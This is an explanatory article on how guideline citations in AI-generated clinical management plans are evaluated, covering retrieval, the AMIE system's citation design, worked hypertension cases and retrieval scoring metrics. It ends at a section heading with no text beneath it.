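# Clinical guideline citations in AI-written management plans: how retrieval and support are checked

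## Clinical guidelines, management plans and what a citation is supposed to show

Some AI systems now write management plans, which list the actions to take for one patient: tests to order, drugs to start or stop, referrals, advice and the date of the next visit. A system may cite a clinical guideline beside an action so that a clinician can look up the basis for the advice before acting on it. Such a citation can fail in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of failure will often miss the others.

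A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a panel of experts gathers the evidence on a condition, weighs the benefits and harms of the possible actions, and recommends what clinicians should do, as Tan, Dai and colleagues describe it in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026). Medical societies and public bodies publish them in large numbers. Tan and colleagues alone collected 3,418 from the past ten years, spanning nine countries or regions and two international organisations.

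*2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) produce guidelines. A writing committee frames clinical questions, searches the literature, tabulates the studies, drafts recommendations and votes on them, and outside reviewers comment. The manual raises the consensus needed for the committee's approval from more than 51% to more than 75%. The stated purpose of the guidelines is to describe "a range of generally acceptable approaches" that suit most patients in most circumstances.

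### One recommendation, taken apart

A guideline may run to a hundred pages, but the unit that matters for a citation is the single recommendation. Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025), in the *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline*, set out the current American advice on high blood pressure (hypertension) on behalf of thirteen professional bodies. One of their recommendations concerns people who also have chronic kidney disease. It comes apart like this:

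| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults |
| Condition | Hypertension and chronic kidney disease, with an eGFR below 60 and at least 30 mg of albumin per gram of creatinine in the urine |
| Action | Treat with an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, but not both |
| Goal | Less cardiovascular disease and slower progression of the kidney disease |
| Strength | Class 1 |
| Level of evidence | B-R |

The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter. Albumin is a protein that leaks into the urine when the kidneys' filters are damaged. ACE inhibitors and ARBs (angiotensin receptor blockers) are two families of drugs that lower blood pressure by acting at different points in the same hormone system.

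The strength of a recommendation is easy to confuse with its level of evidence. Strength is given by the class of recommendation, which expresses how far the expected benefit outweighs the risk and determines the committee's wording. In the American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendations and Level of Evidence to Clinical Strategies* (2019), Class 1 is "strong" and goes with phrases such as "is recommended", while Class 2a is "moderate" and goes with "is reasonable". Class 2b is weaker still, and Class 3 covers actions that have no benefit or do harm. The level of evidence grades the studies that support the recommendation. Level A requires more than one trial, however large. B-R means moderate-quality evidence from randomised trials, B-NR means moderate-quality evidence from non-randomised studies, C-LD means limited data, and C-EO means expert opinion.

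Otto and colleagues treat the two scales as independent, and some recommendations in the blood pressure guideline rate high on one and low on the other. For adults who already have cardiovascular disease, Jones and colleagues recommend starting drugs once the diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) averages 80 or more. This is a Class 1 recommendation based on level C-LD evidence. A plan that described it as "strongly supported by trials" would overstate the evidence, although the recommendation itself is strong.

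Small words in a recommendation's condition also matter. The kidney drug recommendation applies to patients with a low eGFR *and* albumin in the urine. The recommendation just above it, which sets a systolic pressure (the upper reading) target of below 130, applies to patients with a low eGFR *or* albumin in the urine. For someone with a low eGFR and almost no albumin in the urine, the target therefore applies but the drug recommendation does not.

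The edition cited can also determine whether the same drug for the same patient rests on strong advice, moderate advice or none. In the 2017 version, which the 2025 one replaced, an ACE inhibitor was only "reasonable" for patients with kidney disease (Class 2a), and an ARB was a Class 2b option for those who could not tolerate an ACE inhibitor. The 2017 committee also used different criteria for which patients the advice covered. It included anyone with stage 3 disease or worse, but people with milder disease only if their albumin reached 300 mg per gram.

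Otto and colleagues want every recommendation to stand alone as a complete, actionable sentence, and this one does, but a prescriber also needs the surrounding pages. According to the explanatory text, clinicians should recheck electrolytes two to four weeks after starting the drug and should not stop it merely because the eGFR dips by up to 30%. If a plan includes that blood test, a citation to the recommendation alone would not support it. The exclusions are even further from the recommendation. They appear in a separate recommendation (Class 3: Harm), which rules out both drug families for people who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy, and in a table of drugs, which includes a warning against ACE inhibitors for anyone who has had angioedema (a sudden swelling of the face, tongue or throat) while taking one.

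Other guideline bodies record the same parts differently. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the verb to show a recommendation's strength. NICE explains that its committees write "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit, and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. Otto and colleagues tell American committees to avoid "consider" because it is vague. A program that infers strength from wording must therefore take into account which body wrote the recommendation.

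### Why a plan is harder to check than a diagnosis

A diagnosis names what is wrong with the patient. There is usually one best answer, which later tests may confirm. A management plan sets out what to do next, which depends on more than the diagnosis. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) say that management includes choosing investigations, allowing for the patient's preferences and the limits of the health system, and following the disease over time, including decisions to watch and wait. A patient with several conditions may need at least one guideline for each. Palepu and colleagues also note that two physicians with the same information about the same patient may still decide differently, which they see as a large part of why researchers have studied management much less than diagnosis.

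Guidelines allow this and sometimes cause it. For example, a man of 60 has a blood pressure of 150/94, confirmed by readings at home, no diabetes or kidney disease, and a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Jones and colleagues recommend starting him on two drugs from different first-line classes, ideally in one pill. They list four such classes and advise against pairing an ACE inhibitor with an ARB, which leaves five acceptable pairs of classes, and the particular drugs and doses must still be chosen. NICE recommends that his doctor discuss treatment with him, including the option of no treatment, and offer a single drug, a calcium-channel blocker, if he wants treatment. The American guideline also sets a lower blood pressure target than the English one, below 130/80 rather than below 140/90.

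So there are at least seven defensible answers for a fairly ordinary patient, counting his right to decline. An evaluator who compares an AI system's plan with a single reference answer will mark some good plans as wrong. A citation helps because it lets the evaluator see which guideline the plan is based on and judge the plan against that guideline.

### Language models, agents, retrieval and judges

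The systems that write these plans run on language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They write by making that prediction repeatedly, and they produce references the same way. Unless something ties a reference to a real document, the model can produce a plausible title, journal and year for a guideline that does not exist.

An agent is a language model that works in several steps and uses tools before it answers. Given a patient's record, it might list the problems, search a guideline library for each, open two or three documents, draft a plan and then revise it. AMIE, the Google research system that Palepu and colleagues describe, works in a similar way and attaches guideline citations to individual items in its plans.

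Retrieval is the search step that finds guideline documents or passages for the model to read before it writes. It is needed because a model's memory of its training text is patchy and goes out of date, and because a full guideline library is usually too long for a model to read at once. Retrieval does not ensure that the model uses what the search finds or attaches the right passage to the right action. Even when the search returns the correct guideline, the plan can cite it for something it does not contain.

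An automated judge is a language model, or a simpler classifier, that marks a model's output. The evaluator gives it instructions and either a claim with a cited passage or a plan with a guideline, and it returns a verdict such as "supported" or "not supported". Automated judges are useful when there are too many responses for clinicians to read, as with the 514,480 that Tan and colleagues had to mark. But a judge can misread a guideline much as the model under test can, so its verdicts need checking against those of clinicians.

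### Four questions about one citation

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, argue that a list of sources is not the same as a traceable claim. The distinction is useful, though the paper is conceptual and presents no new data. They ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action. In clinical work, the last question has two parts, whether the recommendation covers the patient and whether the action is right for them. A recommendation can cover a patient for whom the action is still wrong, so there are four properties to distinguish.

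*Existence* refers to whether the cited document is real. Checking this takes only the reference and a catalogue, but mistakes are still possible. Jones and colleagues' guideline appeared in the journal *Hypertension*, while PubMed's record of the 2025 guideline lists it in *Circulation* with a different identifier. Both references are genuine, but a program that had only one of them on record might report the other as an error.

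*Support* means that the cited text establishes the claim. The checker has to compare the passage with the claim, but doesn't need to know anything about the patient.

*Applicability* is whether the recommendation covers this patient, in this place, on this date. Assessing it also requires the patient's record, so a judge that sees only the claim and the passage cannot do it. Even the diagnosis can depend on place. A persistent clinic reading of 134/82 is stage 1 hypertension under the American guideline but is below NICE's threshold for hypertension.

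*Correctness* is whether the action is clinically right. Judging it requires considering everything known about the patient, including facts not covered by any guideline.

An invented case shows how these can differ. A 61-year-old woman in Ohio has an average blood pressure of 136/84, an eGFR of 48 and 210 mg of albumin per gram of creatinine in her urine. She takes no blood pressure drugs. An agent writes her a plan that includes starting lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, at 10 mg a day. The examples that follow keep this recommendation the same but change the citation and the facts about her.

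Suppose first that the agent cites a 2024 American guideline on "renoprotective antihypertensive therapy" that it has made up. On the facts given so far, the advice is still sound.

Suppose instead that it cites the 2025 guideline's recommendation to bring systolic pressure below 130 in people with kidney disease. The guideline exists and the passage is about patients like her, but the passage names no drug, so it doesn't support choosing lisinopril.

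The agent now cites the kidney recommendation in the table above, which does support an ACE inhibitor. But the laboratory mixed up two samples, and her albumin is really 12 mg per gram. She no longer meets the recommendation's condition, so the Class 1 advice doesn't apply to her. Lisinopril might still be a fair choice, because Jones and colleagues count ACE inhibitors among the first-line drugs for adults in general and allow, on expert opinion, that they may be considered in kidney disease with little albumin. The prescription is defensible, but the plan overstates how strongly the guideline supports it for her.

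In the final case, her albumin is 210 again. The guideline exists, its text supports the drug, and the recommendation covers her. However, an old note records that her tongue swelled after she took enalapril, another ACE inhibitor. This was angioedema, which can block the airway, and lisinopril could cause it again. The citation passes every check, but the prescription is dangerous. The recommendation offered an ARB as the alternative to an ACE inhibitor, and the agent chose the wrong one for her.

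Some cases are harder to classify. A 34-year-old woman with the same test results who is planning a pregnancy meets every condition of the kidney recommendation, but another chapter of the guideline rules out both drug families for her. One evaluator might count this as a failure of applicability and another as a clinical error. Applicability seems the better category because the guideline has separate recommendations for pregnancy, but the choice affects the reported rates, so evaluators should state which they used.

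Correctness also differs from guideline adherence, which means doing what the applicable guideline advises, with or without a citation. Jones and colleagues write that guidelines meet patients' needs in "most, but not all, circumstances", and NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) states that professionals are not obliged to apply its recommendations. A doctor may leave out a recommended drug because it would interact badly with something the patient cannot stop taking. An evaluator who scores only adherence would mark that plan down even though the doctor was right to leave the drug out.

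## How an agent writes a plan and attaches guideline citations

Google has published the prompts and part of the code behind AMIE, so readers can follow a citation from the guideline library to the finished plan. Palepu and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2025, and the peer-reviewed version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, appeared in *Nature* in June 2026 with a long supplement on how the planning works.

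AMIE has two agents. One chats with the patient by text, and the other, called the Mx Agent (Mx is medical shorthand for management), writes the plan and its citations. The chat agent calls the Mx Agent every few turns, so the plan can lag slightly behind the conversation, but the Mx Agent writes a final version once the conversation ends. The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models had surpassed by the time of peer review, but AMIE's method of attaching citations does not depend on that model.

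### Choosing about six documents out of 627

AMIE's library holds 527 pieces of NICE guidance and 100 entries from BMJ Best Practice, a reference tool for clinicians that gives expert opinion where evidence is scarce. A "guideline citation" from AMIE may therefore point to a BMJ Best Practice entry, which is not strictly a guideline. The library totals about 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Gemini could process only 2 million at once, so the agent has to select which documents to use.

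Before any patient arrives, a language model reads each document and writes an abstract of up to 1,000 words, along with a title if there is none. The abstract must state which population the guideline covers and which clinical questions it answers, and list the conditions, drugs and other interventions it mentions. The later search compares queries only with these titles and abstracts. A typical guideline has 30 to 50 pages, so a recommendation on page 40 helps the search find the guideline only if the abstract mentions its subject.

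For each case, the Mx Agent writes up to five search queries. Each must combine a condition or an aspect of management with the patient's characteristics, such as age. Together, the queries should cover likely and less likely diagnoses, existing conditions and possible drug interactions. They must not name a guideline publisher.

An embedding model called Gecko then turns each query and each abstract into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the abstracts nearest to a query should belong to the most relevant documents. The program ranks the documents in the NICE and BMJ collections separately, then takes documents from each collection in turn until it reaches 256,000 tokens, or about six documents on average. In development tests, this search found over 90% of the guidelines listed as references in the test cases.

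The model receives all six documents in full. Palepu and colleagues preferred this to a more elaborate search for short passages, which would have required deciding where to split each document and would have let errors build up across search steps. The drawback is that the agent's citations also refer to whole documents.

### Four drafts and a merge

While the search is running, the model writes four draft plans from the patient's case alone, because the search has not yet returned any guidelines. A final call then gives the model the case, the drafts and the full text of the retrieved documents, with instructions to write a single coherent plan. The prompt describes the drafts as the work of "different clinicians". The whole process takes about 80 seconds.

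The final answer must follow a template. The model first analyses the patient and lists the goals of management. It then fills in three lists: what to do during the visit, which tests to order, and which treatments or other steps to recommend. Each entry has a field for the action, followed by one for its citations.

The team chose this design after testing several on 20 validation scenarios, each with three visits. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the generated plans with reference plans on nine criteria, including safety and alignment with guidelines. It preferred the generated plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, whichever design had produced them. The team took this as a sign that automated judges favour machine-written text, so it relied on the differences between designs instead. Drafting improved the results, and the team thought it made plans more comprehensive. None of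 the nine criteria covered whether a citation supported the action beside it.

### What the decoding constraint guarantees

For each token of its answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. Before the program picks, a decoding constraint removes every token that would break the template. In the citation field, the only valid entries are the identifiers of the documents retrieved for this patient, which the program lists anew for each case.

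In a simplified example, each identifier is a single token and the model must cite something. Suppose the model gives a probability of 60% to an identifier it has made up, 30% to ng136 (NICE's hypertension guideline) and 10% to bmj26, a BMJ document. The constraint removes the made-up identifier and scales the other two probabilities up to 75% and 25%, so the plan will cite a real document.

So the constraint guarantees that every cited guideline exists. The made-up guideline on "renoprotective antihypertensive therapy" from the lisinopril example could not appear in AMIE's citation field. The constraint also guarantees that the cited document was in the model's context when it wrote the final plan.

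But the constraint cannot compare the document with the action. In the example, it replaced a fabricated reference, which a catalogue search would have exposed, with a real one that may be unrelated to the action. Someone would have to read the document to find that error. AMIE's only safeguard for support is a prompt instruction to cite only when "supporting information can be found in the reference documents". The model can leave the citation field empty when it finds no such information, but nothing forces it to.

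There are two smaller gaps. The action field is free text, so the model could still name a guideline that doesn't exist. And if the search misses the right guideline, the model must cite something else or nothing, even if it can reproduce the right one's contents perfectly.

### When the action comes before its source

Because the model drafts without the guidelines, the actions in a draft can come only from the patient's case and what the model learned in training. If an action survives the merge, there is a further risk that the model will simply look through the retrieved documents for something to cite for it. The merge prompt rather encourages this by telling the model to use any reference documents "to support your final plan". It also tells the model to drop items that do not fit the plan clinically, but not items that the documents fail to support.

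Whether a model drafts the plan before or after retrieving guidelines doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know if the cited guideline supports the action. A model can recall the right treatment from training and then find the recommendation that confirms it, as an experienced doctor might. Drafting without being limited to the retrieved guidelines also lets the plan include the many parts of sensible care that they don't mention.

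A reader may assume that the cited guideline is the reason for the action. That is wrong if the model chose the action first and would have kept it whatever the guideline recommended. A model searching for support may also accept a loose match, such as a document on the right disease that never recommends the test in the plan.

The development tests compared the quality of whole plans and checked whether the cited documents were on a reference list, so they could not show how often either problem occurs. A more direct test would change a recommendation in one of the retrieved documents and rerun the merge with the same drafts. If the action and its citation both stayed the same, the action would not depend on the cited recommendation.

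Removing the drafts would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because the template puts each action before its citations, so the model always words an action before it names a source.

### A sample plan for suspected pheochromocytoma

The *Nature* supplement contains a complete plan for a fictional patient called Gurmeet. His headaches, sweating and high blood pressure suggest a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones. The plan has 14 actions, shortened here:

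| | Action | Documents cited |
|---|---|---|
| | **During the visit** | |
| 1 | Ask about the headaches in detail | none |
| 2 | Ask about other symptoms of pheochromocytoma | bmj163 |
| 3 | Review his medicines, including over-the-counter painkillers | none |
| 4 | Measure blood pressure in both arms, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature | ng136, bmj26 |
| | **Tests to order** | |
| 5 | Electrocardiogram | bmj572 |
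| 6 | Metabolic panel, including glucose, HbA1c, lipids and thyroid function | bmj26, ng136 |
| 7 | Metanephrines (breakdown products of the hormones) in blood and urine | bmj163, ng136 |
| 8 | Kidney function tests | bmj26, ng136 |
| 9 | Consider an abdominal CT or MRI scan if the first tests suggest the tumour | bmj163 |
| | **Treatment, advice and follow-up** | |
| 10 | Less salt, a healthy diet, more exercise, moderate alcohol | ng136, bmj26 |
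| 11 | A short course of painkillers, such as paracetamol | none |
| 12 | Follow-up appointment in one to two weeks | none |
| 13 | Refer to an endocrinologist and a surgeon if tests confirm the tumour | bmj163 |
| 14 | Explain home blood pressure checks and when to seek urgent help | ng136, bmj26, bmj163 |

Ten of the 14 actions have at least one citation, a citation coverage of 71%. Full coverage isn't the aim, since the model is supposed to leave the field empty when it finds no support, and some actions, such as asking about a headache, don't need a guideline to justify them. But the uncited actions also include the only drug in the plan and the date of the next visit, and a clinician might well want a source for those.

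Several actions cite more than one document, so there are 17 pairs of action and document to check. A checker would need to read only four documents (ng136 accounts for six of the pairs, and bmj163 and bmj26 for five each). But each citation links to a whole document and gives no page, section or recommendation number, so for every pair the checker would have to work out which passage, if any, the citation refers to.

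Seventeen is also a low estimate of the work because some items contain more than one action, although the prompt limits each item to one. Item 10 contains four pieces of advice, and item 6 lists four tests on top of the basic panel. A document may support only part of an item. For example, a hypertension guideline is a natural source for measuring blood pressure in both arms but a less obvious one for taking the patient's temperature.

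Every time bmj26 appears, ng136 appears with it. Both documents may give the same standard advice on blood pressure, or the model may have attached the pair to anything connected with blood pressure without looking for a particular passage. A reader can't tell which, because the citations are to whole documents.

### What the plan left out

One of the *Nature* referees compared the plan with BMJ Best Practice's advice on pheochromocytoma and noticed that the plan did not mention genetic testing after diagnosis or consider whether the patient was in a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Palepu and colleagues accepted the first point. On the second, they replied that measuring his blood pressure and reviewing his medicines were potentially consistent with considering a crisis, but agreed that the plan could have done so explicitly. They now acknowledge both omissions in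 the published caption.

Checking all 17 pairs would not have revealed either gap, because a missing action has no citation to check. The referee found the gaps by starting from the guideline and looking for what the plan lacked. Judging by the actions that cite it, bmj163 is probably BMJ's document on pheochromocytoma. If so, the model's input included the advice on genetic testing, but the plan omitted it while citing the same document five times.

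The referee also thought the case was contrived, since the disease rarely presents so obviously. Palepu and colleagues replied that they had deliberately included plenty of clues to test whether AMIE would recognise a rare diagnosis that doctors must not miss. That is reasonable, but it makes the case a poor guide to how AMIE cites guidelines when the diagnosis is uncertain and the search has to cover several diseases.

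AMIE also writes an analysis before each plan, but this is an unreliable way to trace an action back to its source because it can contain steps that played no part in the final plan. In another published example, the patient had depression and was taking escitalopram, an antidepressant. AMIE's analysis recommended teaching the patient the warning signs of heart attack and stroke. The team agreed that this advice was irrelevant, and the final plan left it out. The referee still objected that an error left out of the plan in one case may reach the plan in another.

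### Adding citations afterwards

A developer can use a separate tool to add citations to a finished text instead of having the model cite as it writes. The tool typically takes one claim at a time, searches the library for the closest passage and attaches it if the match is good enough. Palepu and colleagues decided against this. In their view, each citation is a small search within text the model is already reading, and long-context models do this about as well as specialised search methods. They still describe tracing recommendations back to documents as an open problem, especially when the model is given many sources.

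Adding citations after the plan is written has some advantages. The tool can search the whole library, whereas AMIE's final call is given about six documents. It can point to a specific passage, which leaves the reader much less text to check. It can also work on a plan written by anyone, including a doctor.

However, the passage a tool finds this way had no influence on the plan, so it cannot explain why the model chose the action. Similarity is also a weak test of whether a passage supports the action. If a plan combines an ACE inhibitor with an ARB, one of the closest passages in a hypertension guideline would be the warning against combining them, since it names the same drugs. A tool that attached the closest match could cite that warning as support for the combination.

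AMIE's design falls between the two approaches. The model writes the final plan and its citations together, with the documents in its context, but it may have chosen many of the actions beforehand. Systems that copy guideline text word for word are less likely to produce a mismatch between an action and its citation.

### Two systems with less to trace

Some agents use guidelines without citing them for each action. *TheraAgent* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a treatment plan through repeated criticism. A planner writes a plan, and a second module, TheraJudge, scores it on seven dimensions, such as completeness and potential harm, and explains the scores. The planner then tries again, using its three best earlier attempts and TheraJudge's comments on them, for up to ten rounds.

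In this design, TheraJudge, rather than the planner, searches a collection of more than 600 guidelines and other medical documents. On 35 real cases, the system's average score was 92.73 with this arrangement, 90.05 when only the planner could search, and 89.42 with no search. Li and colleagues turned the search off for their main test on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria from physicians, so the system's best-known result did not use retrieved guidelines. The HealthBench conversations come from many countries, and in a separate comparison, adding guidelines lowered the score from 52.36 to 45.96.

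When the search is on, guidelines enter the plan only through TheraJudge's comments, and the planner's prompt does not ask for citations. One published plan, for a 70-year-old man with lung scarring and emphysema, includes the claims that guidelines recommend a high dose of N-acetylcysteine and that the whole plan follows the guidelines of the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society. It gives no title, year or passage, so a doctor who doubted the dose would have to guess which guideline to open. Medical experts nevertheless ranked TheraAgent's plans first in 65.7% of the 35 cases, ahead of those by physicians and by the underlying model alone.

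*LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Care Planning Generation* (Leite, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for emergencies in sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. One agent proposes diagnoses, a second chooses tests and a third chooses treatments. Each searches a small library drawn from a Brazilian hospital's paediatric emergency protocol and a Brazilian paediatric society's guidelines. A fourth agent combines their work into a care plan.

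The team compared three search methods. The first, ordinary similarity search, fetches the five closest text fragments. The second filters the fragments by labels such as disease before searching. The third arranges the protocols as a tree whose nodes each have an identifier, a title and a short description. A language model reads this outline and outputs the relevant identifiers with reasons for the selection, and the program then fetches the full text of those nodes.

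Three physicians rated the safety of each plan for ten invented cases on a five-point scale. With similarity search, 9 of the 30 ratings were 3 or lower, compared with 4 of 30 for tree search. The numbers are small, and safety scores did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.69). Tree search averaged 4.10, only slightly above the 4.07 for plans written with no search. Still, the physicians' complaints about similarity search included diagnoses that did not fit the case and unnecessary chest X-rays and antibiotics, as one would expect if loosely related passages had misled the model.

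Leite and colleagues say their design preserves traceability from one stage to the next. With tree search, a reviewer who has the system's records can see which parts of the protocols each agent read, which is more precise than AMIE's references to whole documents. But the system records this for each stage, not for each action, so a reviewer might learn that the treatment agent had read the section on pain relief and still have to work out which lines of the final plan came from it.

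## How guideline retrieval is scored

An agent can cite the right guideline only if its search finds it, so many evaluators score the search separately from the plan. For each test case, they list the guidelines a good search should return and compare the search results with that list.

### Recall, precision and F1 for one patient

Recall is the share of the relevant guidelines that the search found. Precision is the share of the found guidelines that were relevant.

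Recall = relevant guidelines found ÷ all relevant guidelines

Precision = relevant guidelines found ÷ all guidelines found

In an invented example, a 67-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 48 has just been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The evaluator's reference list contains two guidelines, one on atrial fibrillation and one on type 2 diabetes. The agent's search returns six guidelines, and its plan cites three of them.

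| Rank | Guideline found | On the reference list | Cited in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Atrial fibrillation | yes | yes |
| 2 | Heart failure | no | no |
| 3 | Chronic kidney disease | no | yes |
| 4 | Type 2 diabetes | yes | yes |
| 5 | Thyroid disease | no | no |
| 6 | Stroke rehabilitation | no | no |

The search found both reference guidelines, so recall is 2 ÷ 2, or 100%. Precision is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

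A search could reach perfect recall by returning the whole library. Evaluators therefore often report F1, which combines the two scores and stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For this patient, F1 is 2 × 0.33 × 1 ÷ 1.33, or 0.5. If the search had returned all 627 documents in AMIE's library, recall would still be 100%, but F1 would be below 0.01.

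The order of the results matters too, because many systems pass only the first few to the model. Recall within the top k results, written recall@k, takes this into account:

Recall@k = relevant guidelines among the first k results ÷ all relevant guidelines

Here recall@3 is 50% because the diabetes guideline comes fourth, and recall@5 is 100%. If a system gave the model only the top three documents, the model would have to write the diabetes part of the plan from its training alone.

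Evaluators can apply the same formulas to the guidelines that the plan cites. The three citations include both reference guidelines, so recall is still 100%. Precision rises to 67% and F1 to 0.8 because the model didn't cite three unneeded documents that the search had returned.

The kidney guideline counts as an error in all these figures, although a doctor would probably want it. Kidney function affects the dose of several drugs that prevent stroke in atrial fibrillation, and the choice of diabetes drugs. If the evaluator added this guideline to the list, precision would rise from 33% to 50% for the search and from 67% to 100% for the citations. An incomplete list can also inflate recall. If the evaluator then added a fourth guideline, on bleeding risk, that the search had missed, recall would fall from 100% to 75%.

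### AMIE's validation scenarios

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports a test of this kind on the same 20 three-visit scenarios that the team used to choose AMIE's design. Each visit had a case description, a list of reference guidelines and a reference plan. The agent received only the case description and did not talk with a patient.

The team scored both the search and the guidelines cited in the finished plans. The search's recall exceeded 90% at AMIE's limit of 256,000 tokens. Recall was slightly lower for the citations, since a plan can leave out a guideline that the search found. However, F1 was higher for the citations than for the search at the larger context sizes. The team concluded that the model was ignoring some of the irrelevant documents, as in the example above.

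The team warned that precision and F1 should be read with caution, because each reference list was only one valid set of guidelines, so the count of false positives was probably too high. Their results support this, since plans written from the retrieved documents scored better than plans written from exactly the reference guidelines, which suggests that some of the "false positives" were useful. The evidence is not conclusive, because the automated judge may have favoured longer plans.

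Recall also depends on how much the doctor already knows about the patient. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, generated patient cases from BMJ Best Practice documents, so each case had one document that a search should find. They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash a list of 354 titles and let it choose up to five. It chose the right document in 97.3% of treatment cases, 88.8% of investigation cases and 88.0% of complication cases, but only 56.1% of differential diagnosis cases, where the symptoms could point to many conditions. A high average could therefore hide poor results on first visits, when the diagnosis is often still open.

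Letting the model choose more documents does not necessarily improve the plan. Raising the limit from five to nine increased the average number of documents Gemini chose from 3.84 to 6.22. But beyond a limit of three, the extra text divided the model's attention, which largely offset the benefit of better recall.

### Keyword search, embeddings and model-guided selection

Finding the right guideline still leaves the right section to find. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, compared three ways of doing this across four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. They took 74 subsections and had a language model write three questions from each, giving 222 questions. A search scored a hit if it returned the section from which the question came:

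Hit rate = questions for which the search returned the source section ÷ all questions

With one correct section per question, the hit rate is the same as average recall.

The keyword method, BM25, ranks sections by how often they contain the question's words, with more weight for rare words. The embedding method works like AMIE's search but uses the full text of the sections instead of abstracts. In the model-guided method, a language model reads a summary of about 250 characters for each section and picks the sections that seem relevant.

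| Method | Sections returned | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3 | 63.5% |
| | 5 | 72.5% |
| | 10 | 80.6% |
| Embedding search | 3 | 69.4% |
| | 5 | 79.7% |
| | 10 | 89.2% |
| Model-guided, GLM-4.7-Flash | 3.3 on average | 70.7% |
| Model-guided, GPT-5.4 mini | 3.7 | 85.6% |
| Model-guided, GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 86.2% |
| Model-guided, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 86.5% |
| Model-guided, GLM-5.2 | 3.9 | 91.0% |
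| Model-guided, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.2 | 91.9% |
| Model-guided, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.5 | 92.8% |
| Model-guided, Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.9 | 93.2% |

All but one of the language models beat both other methods when those methods returned five sections, even though the models returned fewer. Embedding search did almost as well when it could return ten sections, but the model writing the answer would then have had about twice as much to read.

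Zhang and colleagues consider their hit rates conservative, because a section other than the expected one may answer a question just as well and still count as a miss. The model-guided figures may be too high, however, because the same language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote both the questions and the section summaries. The two may therefore resemble each other more than a doctor's question would resemble a summary.

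In a German study, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) split two guidelines, on carotid artery disease and acute stroke, into 770 fragments and had a model write questions from 384 of them. Keyword search returned the right fragment among its first five results for 82.0% of the questions, compared with 34.1% to 78.4% for four embedding models. The best two embedding models did not differ significantly from keyword search.

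Both teams tested the same embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It beat keyword search by 79.7% to 72.5% on the American guidelines but lost by 70.1% to 82.0% on the German ones. Vach and colleagues suggest that embedding models may not represent specialised medical terms well. Text length may also matter, because a question written from a short fragment is likely to repeat that fragment's words, which helps keyword search. A developer therefore can't assume that the method with the best published hit rate will work best on a different set of guidelines.

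### What experts found in the retrieved passages

In both comparisons, the library was certain to contain an answer to every question. A more realistic test uses questions that people wrote without looking at the library, and someone then has to read the search results and decide which are relevant. Language models can do some of this work. *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care*, for example, describes using two models to judge recall and precision.

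Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts judge the passages retrieved for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the American medical licensing examination. The library included research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and clinical guidelines. For each question, the experts compared the first 16 passages with a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these facts.

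By this fairly lenient standard, only 22% of the passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported only 33% of the required facts. This figure is the most informative for management plans, because a search can find a relevant passage for one action and nothing for the rest. Results were worse for the examination questions, which contain long case histories like those an agent might receive. Only 15% of the passages for these questions were relevant, and 37% of the questions had no relevant passage.

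Two of the experts independently marked a sample of 1,280 passage-fact pairs and agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.757. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Kim and colleagues also checked which passages the models cited. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. Of the passages it cited, 41% were relevant, compared with 22% of the search results, so it filtered out some of the irrelevant material, as AMIE seems to have done. But it cited only 49% of the relevant passages it was given. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, cited 28% of them.

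With these passages, the share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell by one percentage point. Kim and colleagues then trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and had the model rewrite its search query. On one set of examination questions, the two changes together raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% with no retrieval to as much as 64.8%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant text better, but they still can't cite a passage that the search didn't return.

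### What retrieval adds to guideline answers

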